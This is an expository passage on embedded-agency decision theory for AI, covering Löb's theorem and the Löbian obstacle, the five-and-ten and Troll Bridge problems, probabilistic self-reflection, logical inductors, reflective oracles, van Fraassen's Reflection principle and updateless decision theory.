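The same question has an exact answer if we replace "knows" with "can prove from the axioms of Peano arithmetic". Most mathematicians believe that everything provable from these axioms is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 how little of this the axioms can prove about themselves. Write □p for "p is provable". In the form given by Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, the theorem is

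$$\Box(\Box p\to p)\to\Box p$$

If the system proves "if p is provable, then p", it also proves p. So a consistent system can prove that its proofs of p are reliable only when it already proves p.

The proof uses another sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then p", and assume that the system proves □p → p.

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check proofs, so it also proves "L is provable". Combining this with L gives a proof of p.
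2. The system can go through line 1 itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then p is provable".
3. By assumption, it also proves "if p is provable, then p". So it proves "if L is provable, then p".
4. That sentence is L, so the system has proved L.
5. It can check this proof too, so it proves "L is provable". With line 3, it proves p.

If p is "0 = 1", then □p → p means that the system never proves 0 = 1, so it is consistent. A consistent system doesn't prove 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The restriction also applies to harmless statements. Unless Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, it can't even prove that the conjecture would be true if it had a proof.

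So the note in the agent's memory doesn't give it a proof of p. It can keep the original proof or prove p again. It can also add an axiom that everything provable from its old axioms is true, but then it is reasoning in a new system, and it has no proof that the new system is reliable.

### Approving a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff ran into this limit when they modelled an AI that builds its own replacement. Their 2013 paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, is about agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which in turn approve others, repeating like tiles on a floor.

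Suppose a program controls the circuit breakers in a building and switches on a circuit only after proving that nobody will be hurt. It designs a faster successor that will follow the same rule and use the same axioms. Before installing the successor, the first program tries to prove that it is safe. The first program can prove that if the successor ever switches on circuit 7, then "switching on circuit 7 is safe" is provable. To conclude that switching on circuit 7 is safe, it must infer that the statement is true from the fact that it is provable. By Löb's theorem, the first program can prove that this inference holds only if it can already prove that switching on circuit 7 is safe.

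This is the Löbian obstacle. The program would have to settle all of its successor's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) repeats Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement that an agent should be able to trust another without predicting exactly what it will do. The program can't meet this requirement even for a copy of itself. Although it acts on each proof it finds, it can't endorse the general policy of doing so.

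A program can approve a successor that uses the old system if the program first adds the axiom that everything provable in that system is true. But that successor can't approve another like itself. A line of a hundred generations would need about a hundred layers of extra axioms at the start, and each generation would have one layer fewer than its parent. This is a strange restriction on self-improvement, since a designer would hope for successors that reason at least as powerfully as their parents.

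### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to make a bad decision about its next action. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the rules of its world, in which it keeps whichever bill it takes. For a fixed time, it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

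It seems no such proof should exist. But let P be the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0."

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search will find a proof that favours the $5, and the agent will take the $5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
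5. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5. (Versions of Löb's theorem exist for proof searches of limited length.)

Line 2 treats the agent's own reliability as known by assuming that the search will succeed and that the agent will then do what its program dictates. Given those assumptions, the agent cannot take the $10, so any conclusion follows from supposing that it does, including that it gets nothing. P is true, but the agent mistakenly uses it to predict what would happen if it took the $10.

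Changing the order of the search helps only in easy cases. The agent could look for any proof about the two payoffs, shortest first, and take the bill with the higher payoff according to that proof. It would then quickly find the honest proof that the $10 bill pays 10. But if the world computes the payoff in a complicated way that always gives the same amount, the honest proof gets longer, while the spurious one hardly does.

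Using credences doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 can't calculate what to expect given that it does, because the formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Suppose a robot always takes the left path, worth 5, instead of the right path, worth 10. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably do something ruinous, worth −100. (The payoffs are invented.) Given that it goes right, it expects about −100, so it goes left and never gets the experience that would correct its forecast. Demski and Garrabrant comment that if the robot always goes left because of this reasoning, it has gone wrong.

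The robot could instead take each path occasionally at random, as the robot that helped the learner with slot machines did. This works in many repeated problems, as long as the robot can't predict when it will explore. But an action taken unpredictably can have a different result from the same action taken as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. She might get away with a rare random theft, because the interviewer couldn't predict it or wouldn't hold it against her. If she concluded from this that stealing benefits her and made it her policy, the interviewer would see that and not hire her.

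People manage to take the $10 without any of this machinery. Someone who knows that she will take it may believe something absurd about taking the $5, such as that she would do it only if she had gone blind. That belief is harmless because it still makes the $5 look worse. A formal agent can be just as certain that it will take the $5 and believe something equally absurd about taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant don't offer a general account of how an agent should reason about an action it can prove it won't take.

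### Troll Bridge

One proposed safeguard, the chicken rule, makes an agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent knows that taking the $10 pays 10, so P would let it prove that it won't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, contradicting the proof, so no such proof can exist as long as the agent's axioms are consistent.

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents a problem in which this safeguard fails. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge and get 10, or stay put and get 0. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as unsound logic, a troll under the bridge will blow it up and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

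The agent searches for proofs of each action's payoff and takes the action with the highest proved payoff. If it has not proved that crossing has a good payoff, it stays. Let C be the statement "If the agent crosses, it gets −10."

1. Suppose C is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. So arithmetic proves both that crossing pays −10 and that it pays something else. Arithmetic can also confirm that the agent crosses, by tracing its program. It therefore proves a contradiction.
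4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

The agent finds the proof of C and does not cross. Its caution is understandable, because it could not have proved that the bridge was safe without proving that arithmetic is consistent. But it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, rather than certain that there would be an explosion.

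The agent treats its own reliability as known when it accepts C after line 5. It believes C only because its axioms prove it, and the bridge's safety depends on whether those axioms can be trusted.

The mistake is more serious for an agent that weighs risks. Suppose the agent has credences and gives probability 1 to everything it can prove. It crosses if its credence that it will cross is 0 (the chicken rule), and otherwise chooses the action with the higher expected value. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance of that, it ought to value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

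But if the agent could prove that crossing yields −10, it would expect −10 from crossing. Only the chicken rule could then make it cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10. Its credence of 1% does not affect this reasoning. Even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, the agent would give up the 10 points to avoid it.

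A reader of Demski's post suggested that the agent's reasoning is sane. The agent would cross only if it had proved its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so it should not cross. An observer who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge can soundly infer that its logic is inconsistent. Demski objects to the agent using this inference to choose. A chess player judging a move has to work out its consequences without first assuming that she would have to be mad to play it. Otherwise she might reject a move as mad when it looks mad only because she always rejects it. The objection is stronger against the agent with credences, because the agent that needs a proof of safety could never have justified crossing.

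Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an agent based on a logical inductor with random exploration may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the Löbian argument and stop crossing. In this version of the problem, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses only to explore. An agent that learns only from rewards and proves nothing can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

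The chicken rule prevents spurious proofs in problems like five-and-ten but exposes the agent to Troll Bridge. Demski thinks it would be too drastic to drop the rule without another way to reject spurious proofs. He also allows that the problem may be too hard to solve, and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it. He uses Troll Bridge to test theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently, and doesn't claim that such cases are common.

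### Credences about one's own credences

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing proof with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truths. They wanted an agent that could hold accurate beliefs about its own credences, and they required that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

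$$a<P(\varphi)<b\ \Longrightarrow\ P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1$$

The corner marks show that the agent is referring to the sentence φ by name. If the agent's credence in φ is between 0.94 and 0.96, it is certain that its credence is in that range. Because a and b can be arbitrarily close together, the agent knows its credence to any precision. But the principle uses "less than" throughout, so the agent need not be certain of the exact value.

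That slight imprecision prevents a paradox. Let H be the sentence "The agent's credence in H is below 0.5." If the agent's credence in H were below 0.5, it would be certain of that and therefore of H, so its credence would be 1. If its credence were above 0.5, it would be certain of that and therefore that H was false, so its credence would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so its credence must be exactly 0.5. An agent that knew its credence was exactly 0.5 would be certain that H was false. Under the principle, it knows only that its credence is between 0.499 and 0.501, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on. It can therefore still assign probability 0.5 to its credence being just below 0.5.

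The slack also blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, which relies on the system proving that it has proved L. An agent whose credence in L is exactly 1 is certain that its credence is above 0.999, but may not be certain that it is 1. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning.

However, the agent can't be certain that it satisfies the principle, so it can't fully endorse the rule it follows. Let G be "The agent's credence in G is below 1." If its credence were below 1, it would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which is a contradiction. So its credence in G is 1, which makes G false. The agent is therefore certain of something false, although the error is smaller than any fraction you could name. If it were also certain that it was coherent and satisfied the principle, it could follow this argument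 and become certain that G was false, which is impossible when its credence in G is 1.

Christiano and his colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such credences exist, but the theorem doesn't show how to compute them, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges. The principle also covers only what the agent believes about its own credences, so an agent can know that its credence in "the circuit is dead" is about 0.95 when 0.2 would be more reasonable.

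### A logical inductor's trust in its later prices

A program can compute a logical inductor's prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that these prices gradually become accurate about themselves. The result covers any sequence of sentences that a program can generate efficiently. On day n, the inductor also prices the claim that its current price for the nth sentence lies in a given interval. That claim's price is close to 1 if the sentence's price is clearly inside the interval and close to 0 if it is clearly outside. The errors shrink to zero as n grows, and the margin that counts as "clearly" can shrink to zero too.

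The inductor handles paradoxical sentences much as Christiano's agent handles H. Suppose the nth sentence is "The price of this sentence on day n is below 0.5." If the prices stayed well below 0.5, the sentences would be true and traders would profit by buying, and if they stayed well above, the sentences would be false and traders would profit by selling. The prices therefore approach 0.5. Each sentence's truth then depends on a tiny difference between its price and 0.5, which traders can't exploit because their orders have to change continuously with the price.

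A further theorem is about trusting a later self. Write Pₙ for the prices on day n, and let f(n) be some later day. Roughly,

$$P_n\big(\varphi_n\mid P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p\big)\gtrsim p$$

where the sign means that any shortfall disappears as n grows. (The exact theorem replaces the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one.) Suppose the inductor now gives a price of 0.1 to the claim that some distant decimal of pi is a 7. On the supposition that its price will be above 0.9 a thousand days later, it should now price the claim at about 0.9 or more. Dorst and colleagues asked for the same relationship between you and an expert in their condition of Total Trust, applied here to a single sentence. An agent that relies on proof can't make the corresponding inference from "I will have proved p" to p.

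The inductor also gains some confidence in its axioms. Suppose Peano arithmetic is consistent. On day n, the inductor can assign a probability to the claim that no proof of up to, say, 2ⁿ characters derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic. As n grows, this probability approaches 1, long before the inductor could check all those proofs. Its probability for the claim that no proof of any length derives a contradiction converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

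Like the inductor's other guarantees, this one doesn't specify when the trust will hold. The theorem also covers only later prices from the same algorithm, so the breaker program would need some other reason to trust a successor with a different design. The report about Troll Bridge suggests that an agent can have well-behaved beliefs about its beliefs and still make a poor choice.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

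A different approach gives every program access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the same device. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes it for programs that can toss coins and output a 0 or a 1. You give the oracle a program, its input and a threshold, and ask whether the program will output 1 with a probability above the threshold. If the program always halts, the oracle answers correctly unless the probability equals the threshold, in which case it may answer at random.

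A program can ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes, and the program would always output 0. If it were below, the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictions, so the probability is exactly one half, and the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin. The random answer avoids a contradiction, as the slack in the reflection principle does. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that such oracles exist.

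Kusum applies them to Solomonoff induction, which weights hypotheses by how short their descriptions are. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can be thrown off by a world that reacts to its forecasts. Take a sequence of bits in which every even bit copies the one before it. The odd bits follow no known rule. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that if someone chooses the odd bits using the predictor's own forecasts, it may never become reliably confident about the even ones. (A normalised version, whose probabilities always sum to 1, does learn the pattern.)

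With a reflective oracle O, the predictor ξ can consider hypotheses built from its own forecasts. Let ν be the hypothesis that copies ξ's forecasts for the odd bits and is certain that each even bit repeats the last. Because ν is among the hypotheses that ξ takes into account, ξ can never fall far behind it. For any sequence x,

$$\sum_{t\le n}\ln\frac{\nu(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\le k\ln 2$$

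where k depends on how many bits it takes to describe ν, and x with the subscript <t stands for the bits before the tth. On odd bits, the two forecasts are equal and the logarithm is 0. On even bits, ν gives the right answer probability 1, so each time ξ gives it one half or less, the sum grows by at least ln 2. If k were 20, this could happen at most 20 times, however the odd bits were chosen. The predictor's confidence in the right even bit therefore approaches 1.

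The predictor learns this without any model of where the odd bits come from. Kusum also proves a form of calibration for every sequence. If the predictor keeps making forecasts in any chosen range, its average error on those forecasts goes to zero. A logical inductor has no such guarantee without regular feedback. Kusum's predictor gets that feedback because it sees each bit before forecasting the next.

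Proof-based agents have no comparable way to reason about a world that contains reasoners as powerful as themselves. But a program can only approach a reflective oracle in the limit, not compute one. The oracle also removes most of the logical uncertainty that a real agent would face. For example, a predictor can get the googolth decimal of pi at once by querying the oracle about a program that calculates it. So the theory covers self-reference but doesn't explain how to reason before a calculation is finished. Kusum's results are also limited to prediction and don't cover choosing actions.

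### Trusting a successor without a proof

Demski and colleagues return to the problem of successors, this time using credences. Their agent can force one of its later decisions in advance, as the breaker program might by hard-wiring its successor to leave circuit 7 off. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to do this. The agent only has to know that its later choice will have the highest expected utility by its own calculation, not which action it will choose. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the agent doesn't need a proof that the later choice is safe.

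However, the theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the agent expects its later choice, whatever it turns out to be, to be worth at least as much as the best action it could pick out now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They consider the assumption almost a violation of the requirement that an agent should be able to trust another without predicting its actions. A bounded agent may have good reasons to doubt that its later calculation will go well, and the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that acts on those doubts. The proof also covers only interventions that change a single decision, and they describe all their results as preliminary sketches.

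## Reflective consistency: whether the agent would keep its own rules

An agent that can design its successor may also be able to redesign itself. It is reflectively consistent if, by its own standards, it would choose to keep its way of reasoning and deciding.

The electrician isn't reflectively consistent. Before she asks her colleague, she would rather drop her logging habit, because it leads her into a bet that loses 0.55 on average, but once she has made the entry she sees nothing wrong with the habit. An agent's approval of its own rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is good if the rule has removed the agent's reasons for doubt.

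Decision theorists more often discuss dynamic consistency, which means never making a plan and then abandoning it. This is a weaker requirement than reflective consistency, because an agent can meet it by planning only what it knows it will do, even if that is foolish. Reflective consistency is closer to what philosophers call self-recommendation. A decision theory recommends itself if someone who uses it to choose a decision theory is permitted to choose that same theory. In the discussion of Soto (2024), *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a reader points to work on this idea from Brian Skyrms in 1982 to Richard Pettigrew in 2023. The idea matters in practice for AI, because a program may be able to edit its own code. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that dynamically inconsistent AI systems have an incentive to modify themselves, and that doing so is risky.

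### Deferring to your future self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle that the electrician violates. Write Cr₀ for her credences now and Cr₁ for her credences at some later time. In the form given by Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, the principle is

$$Cr_0(A\mid Cr_1(A)=r)=r$$

This is the rule of Reflection again, with your future self as the expert. It implies that your credence now should equal your expected future credence. If you think your credence is equally likely to end up at 0.9 or 0.3, it should be 0.6 now.

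The electrician satisfies this averaged version. She starts with a credence of 0.5 that the circuit is dead, and her colleague is equally likely to report that it is dead or live. If she logs whichever report she gets as certain, her credence will go to 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. But she violates the full principle, because her current probability that the circuit is dead, given that her credence will be 1, is only 0.95. Her overconfidence doesn't change the average because her errors in the two directions cancel out.

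Van Fraassen defended his principle with a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss. Here is how a bookmaker could use one against the electrician, if he knew about her habit but nothing about the circuit:

1. Before she asks her colleague, the bookmaker pays her $95 for a ticket worth $100 if the circuit is dead. They agree to cancel the sale unless her credence goes to 1. She thinks the price is fair.
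2. They also bet $2.50 at even odds on whether her credence will go to 1. She wins if it does.
3. If it does, he sells her an identical ticket for $100, which now seems fair to her.

If her credence goes to 1, the two tickets cancel. She has lost $5 on them and won $2.50, so she is down $2.50. If her credence goes to 0, she loses the $2.50 bet. A similar set of bets works against anyone who violates Reflection, under mild technical conditions.

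Even so, most examples in the literature suggest that people should sometimes violate Reflection. David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take LSQ tonight, then by Reflection you should be 99% confident now that you can fly. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti but expect to forget this meal. You will remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so by Reflection your credence now that you are eating spaghetti should be 0.1.

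Frank Arntzenius devised a case in which your memory works perfectly. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. You are now in the mountains and can see them. Your credence that you are taking the mountain route should be 1, even though it will drop to 1/2 when you arrive, because you won't be able to tell then that your memories are accurate.

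Van Fraassen (1995) later replied to his critics and no longer relied on Dutch books to support the principle. Most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would impair his judgment.

### What a guaranteed loss shows

Christensen rejected all diachronic Dutch book arguments. He argued that a conflict between your credences today and your credences tomorrow is no more irrational than a disagreement between two people. Briggs objects that nobody could draw inferences or make plans without some coherence between earlier and later selves. Rejecting these arguments would also mean giving up the usual Dutch book argument for conditioning, which relies on bets at different times too.

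Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock instead defended Reflection for a mildly idealised "Rational Joe". He sometimes misjudges his evidence, but expects his overestimates of its support for a claim to balance his underestimates. The electrician's errors also balance, but she violates Reflection, so balanced errors guarantee only the averaged version.

Briggs argues that the Dutch book against someone who doesn't update by conditioning shows that she is incoherent, while the book against someone who violates Reflection may show only that she doubts herself, and she may be right to. Briggs proves from the rules of probability, under some idealising assumptions, that someone should obey Reflection if she is certain that she will condition on true evidence. Few people can be certain of that, but someone who is nearly certain should come close to obeying Reflection.

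On this account, the electrician's credence of 0.95 is correct, and the bookmaker profits from her logging habit. She could satisfy Reflection either by raising her credence to 1 now or by breaking the habit. Raising her credence would protect her from this bookmaker but make her beliefs worse. Someone who has already swallowed LSQ can't prevent the later belief, but she can lock the door to the roof to keep herself from acting on it.

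### A mugging over a digit

An agent without these faults can still want to change its rules. Suppose it always conditions on truths and knows this about itself, so that it satisfies Reflection. A reliable predictor called Omega makes it an offer that depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi, which the agent hasn't calculated, is odd or even. If the digit is odd, Omega will ask for $100. If it is even, Omega will pay $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 had the digit been odd.

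If the agent thinks both cases are equally likely, being someone who pays is worth

$$0.5\times 10{,}000-0.5\times 100=4{,}950$$

The agent then learns that the digit is odd. Paying is now worth −$100, so it refuses. Before it calculated the digit, it would have spent up to $4,950 on a device that forced it to pay. The agent is therefore not reflectively consistent, even though all its credences were reasonable.

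The original version of this problem uses a coin and is called counterfactual mugging. A careful planner who knows she will refuse to pay never plans to pay, so she is dynamically consistent. But beforehand she would still rather be someone who pays. I. J. Good's theorem that free information does no harm doesn't apply, because it assumes the payoffs don't depend on how someone else expects you to use the information.

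Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game with the same structure but no supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card, which is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by being honest, and he understands how Alice thinks. When her card is Low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents because Bob will say 1/2. So if Alice does what is best given the card she has seen, she will always show Low cards. Bob will then know that any hidden card is High, which will cost her $1. She loses 50 cents on average this way, but only 25 cents if she never shows a card.

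### Choosing the policy beforehand

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) handles both cases. The agent considers policies, each of which specifies an action for everything it might observe. It picks the policy with the highest expected value under the credences it had before observing anything, and then follows that policy. Under UDT, Alice hides her Low card and the agent pays Omega.

An updateless agent can still learn. For example, its policy can be to press a red button when it sees a red light and a blue button when it sees a blue one. In a comment on Soto's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes such an agent's learning as reacting to information the way its past self would have wanted. The agent doesn't reconsider which policy is best after it gets the information.

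When Omega's offer depends on a coin, the agent's policy needs only two entries. Calculations are harder to plan for, because after years of doing mathematics an agent will know things that its earlier self couldn't have listed, let alone assigned actions to. The earlier self would have to choose a program for its later self to run, and hope that this more capable reasoner would use it as intended. Approving a successor is difficult in a similar way. Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, and they list logical updatelessness, the extension of UDT to uncertainty about logic, as an open problem.

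### If the digit had been different

Unlike a coin flip, which could have landed the other way, an odd digit of pi could not have been even. The agent's prior still assigns the impossible even case a probability of one half, and Omega pays the $10,000 only in that case.

Omega has a similar difficulty. Suppose the digit is even. Omega has to determine what the agent would have done after learning that it was odd, so it might run a copy of the agent and tell the copy that the digit is odd. But the copy might check the calculation, find that the digit is even, and realise that it is inside a prediction. It would then hand over simulated money to earn the real agent $10,000. To prevent this, Omega would have to falsify the calculation and perhaps other parts of arithmetic that the copy could use to check it.

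Nobody has a general rule for how far these changes should go. The five-and-ten agent faced the same problem when it had to work out what would follow from something it could prove false. Soto doubts that there is an answer independent of how the observer describes the world. If there isn't, then "you would have paid if the digit had been odd" may be true under one method of prediction and false under another, and the agent's earnings will depend on which method Omega uses.

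### How ignorant the deciding self should be

One way to give both cases some weight is to let a reasoner that doesn't yet know the digit decide. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes letting a logical inductor at an early stage choose the policy that its later stages follow, since the early stage can still assign value to a case that a later stage would know to be impossible.

A stage that knows the digit will refuse Omega. But at a very early stage, the inductor's prices may be nonsense, since the logical induction criterion requires little on any particular day. If that stage gave the digit only a 0.1% chance of being even, it would value paying at −$89.90 and choose to refuse for no good reason. It would also be ignorant of easier facts. If Omega used the first digit of pi, which is 3, a sufficiently early stage might give that digit a 50% chance of being even, and would then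 commit the agent to paying.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a 2024 essay by Abram Demski, makes this more uncomfortable by repeating the offer. Omega returns every week and uses the same digit each time. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950 each week, so an agent that follows UDT pays forever. After a hundred weeks it has spent $10,000 for the sake of a case it has long known to be impossible. This agent does the reverse of what the electrician did, acting as if a known fact were still uncertain.

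Demski also imagines Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. Suppose the agent's prior gives Lizard World a probability of 0.001 and the reward there is $5 million. By refusing Omega, the agent gains $5,000 on average from the lizards and loses about $4,945 on Earth, so it refuses. No amount of experience on Earth will change this, because the agent keeps using its prior. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior is likely to include something like Lizard World.

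Demski suggests making the agent updateless relative to a prior that lags behind its evidence but eventually takes in every fact. Such an agent might pay Omega for some weeks and then stop. In an imaginary debate, an opponent objects that this agent would want to rewrite itself to keep paying forever. Demski replies that he knew of no theorem showing that even an agent using UDT would choose not to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues have since sketched results of that kind for several versions of UDT, but only under strong assumptions, including the one about trusting later choices.

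His better reply is that the opponent treats the prior as correct. If the prior is just where the agent happened to start, the fact that it favours a policy may be a poor reason to follow that policy. The updateless agent is reflectively consistent because it judges everything from one fixed standpoint, and it would be just as consistent if that standpoint were foolish.

### Committing before thinking

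Commitments made in ignorance are most dangerous when other agents respond to them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each would prefer the other to swerve. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider a driver, Alice, whose opponent predicts what she will do. A crash gives her −10. If she is committed to driving on whatever happens, the opponent swerves and she gets 0. If she is willing to swerve, the opponent drives on and she gets −1. She therefore commits to driving on.

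But some opponents may be crazy and drive on regardless. If the probability of this is c, her commitment is worth −10c, which is worse than −1 whenever c is above 0.1. Suppose she made the commitment without ever having thought of crazy opponents, and the possibility occurs to her only now, when she sees a car that isn't swerving.

A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan and may crash. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of everything it can think of now, then follows the best policy under that prior. If Alice decides that she should have given crazy opponents a probability of one half, driving on is worth −5, so she swerves.

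However, an ordinary opponent that can predict this will drive at her just to make her think of crazy opponents. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They would rather accept some exploitation. Their method is for possibilities the agent had never thought of, but an agent facing Omega had thought of both parities from the start. They leave logical uncertainty to future work.

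Soto argues that even thinking about an opponent can leave an agent worse off. The more Alice's choice depends on what she works out about the other driver, the more the other driver can gain by being stubborn. Both drivers therefore have a reason to commit before thinking any further, and if both commit to driving on, they crash. Alice can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what she had learned.

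Yudkowsky objects that a rational agent should never have reason to fear information, unless another agent punishes it for knowing something and accepts a loss to do so. Soto accepts that an updateless agent can learn safely. But it still has to decide in advance which facts may influence its actions, and agents that start with different priors may make incompatible decisions. Soto gives reasons to expect trouble but doesn't prove it will occur, and allows that advanced agents might find most kinds of thinking safe before they get stuck.

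### The case for simply updating

An agent that has calculated the digit knows that paying Omega would lose it $100 and gain it nothing. The $10,000 seemed possible only because the agent hadn't finished the calculation. An agent that updates also doesn't have to decide which of its past selves to obey, or worry about what that self believed.

If the agent learns of Omega's offer before it calculates the digit, it can sign a contract to pay, and so collect the same expected $4,950. Its rule then costs it money only when it hears of the offer too late or cannot bind itself. Soto points out that the agent still has to choose its contracts before it knows the relevant facts, so they can go wrong in the same way as an updateless policy. But it signs contracts one at a time, and can avoid signing any about questions it doesn't yet understand.

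A reader of Soto's post proposes a compromise in which the agent updates on the results of its calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent would hide a Low card from Bob and refuse to pay for an odd digit. The reader accepts the loss from refusing because the rule never discourages clear thinking and because muggings over digits probably aren't common. Soto replies that bargaining can have the same structure as a mugging, and that other agents may exploit anyone who follows this rule. Soto also doubts there is a sharp line between calculation and observation. For example, an agent that reads the digit off a calculator has observed the result of a calculation.

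An agent can also pay Omega without accepting UDT. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats the reason to pay as something like cooperating with your past self, which it places outside decision theory. People often keep a promise that no longer benefits them, and they don't have to pretend to have forgotten what they know.

For digits of pi, the case for updating seems stronger than the case for paying. The case for updating is weaker for Alice's card, since people do have secrets and others do draw conclusions from their silence. Soto compares updating to cautious betting, which gives up some expected winnings to avoid ruin, but adds that agents that update might instead be exploited and lose their resources. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

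### Learning values without updating

An updateless AI may also fail to learn what people want. *Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, gives an example. People value either rainbows or puppies, and the AI's prior gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. The AI can find out which is true within seconds of being switched on. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

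In the simple version, only what happens in the actual world matters. In the other version, people also care just as much about what the AI would have done in the world where they had the opposite values. The expected values by the AI's prior are:

| Policy | People care about the actual world | People care about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
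| Find out, then make what people value | 95 | 95 |

In the second version, an AI following UDT makes rainbows whatever it finds out. Even if it learns with certainty that people value puppies, it gives them none.

Demski proposes that the two hypotheses should bargain. If they can't agree, the AI does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise, it picks the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. Here, any gain for rainbows is a loss for puppies, so no bargain benefits both, and people who value puppies get at least as much as an updating AI would give them.

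A commenter objected that if people really care about both worlds equally, making only rainbows is right, because rainbows are worth more. Demski answered that the even odds represent uncertainty about people's true values, and that people who actually value puppies would suffer an avoidable catastrophe. They disagree about whether the AI should maximise expected value under its prior or protect people's actual values, whatever they turn out to be.

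Demski acknowledges that the bargaining breaks down if two hypotheses are exact opposites, because whatever one gains the other loses, so the product can never rise above zero. A robot that can't tell a reward function R from −R by watching people would have such a pair among its hypotheses. If every hypothesis has an opposite in the set, no policy improves on the fallback for all of them, and the AI has no reason to depart from what an updating agent would do.
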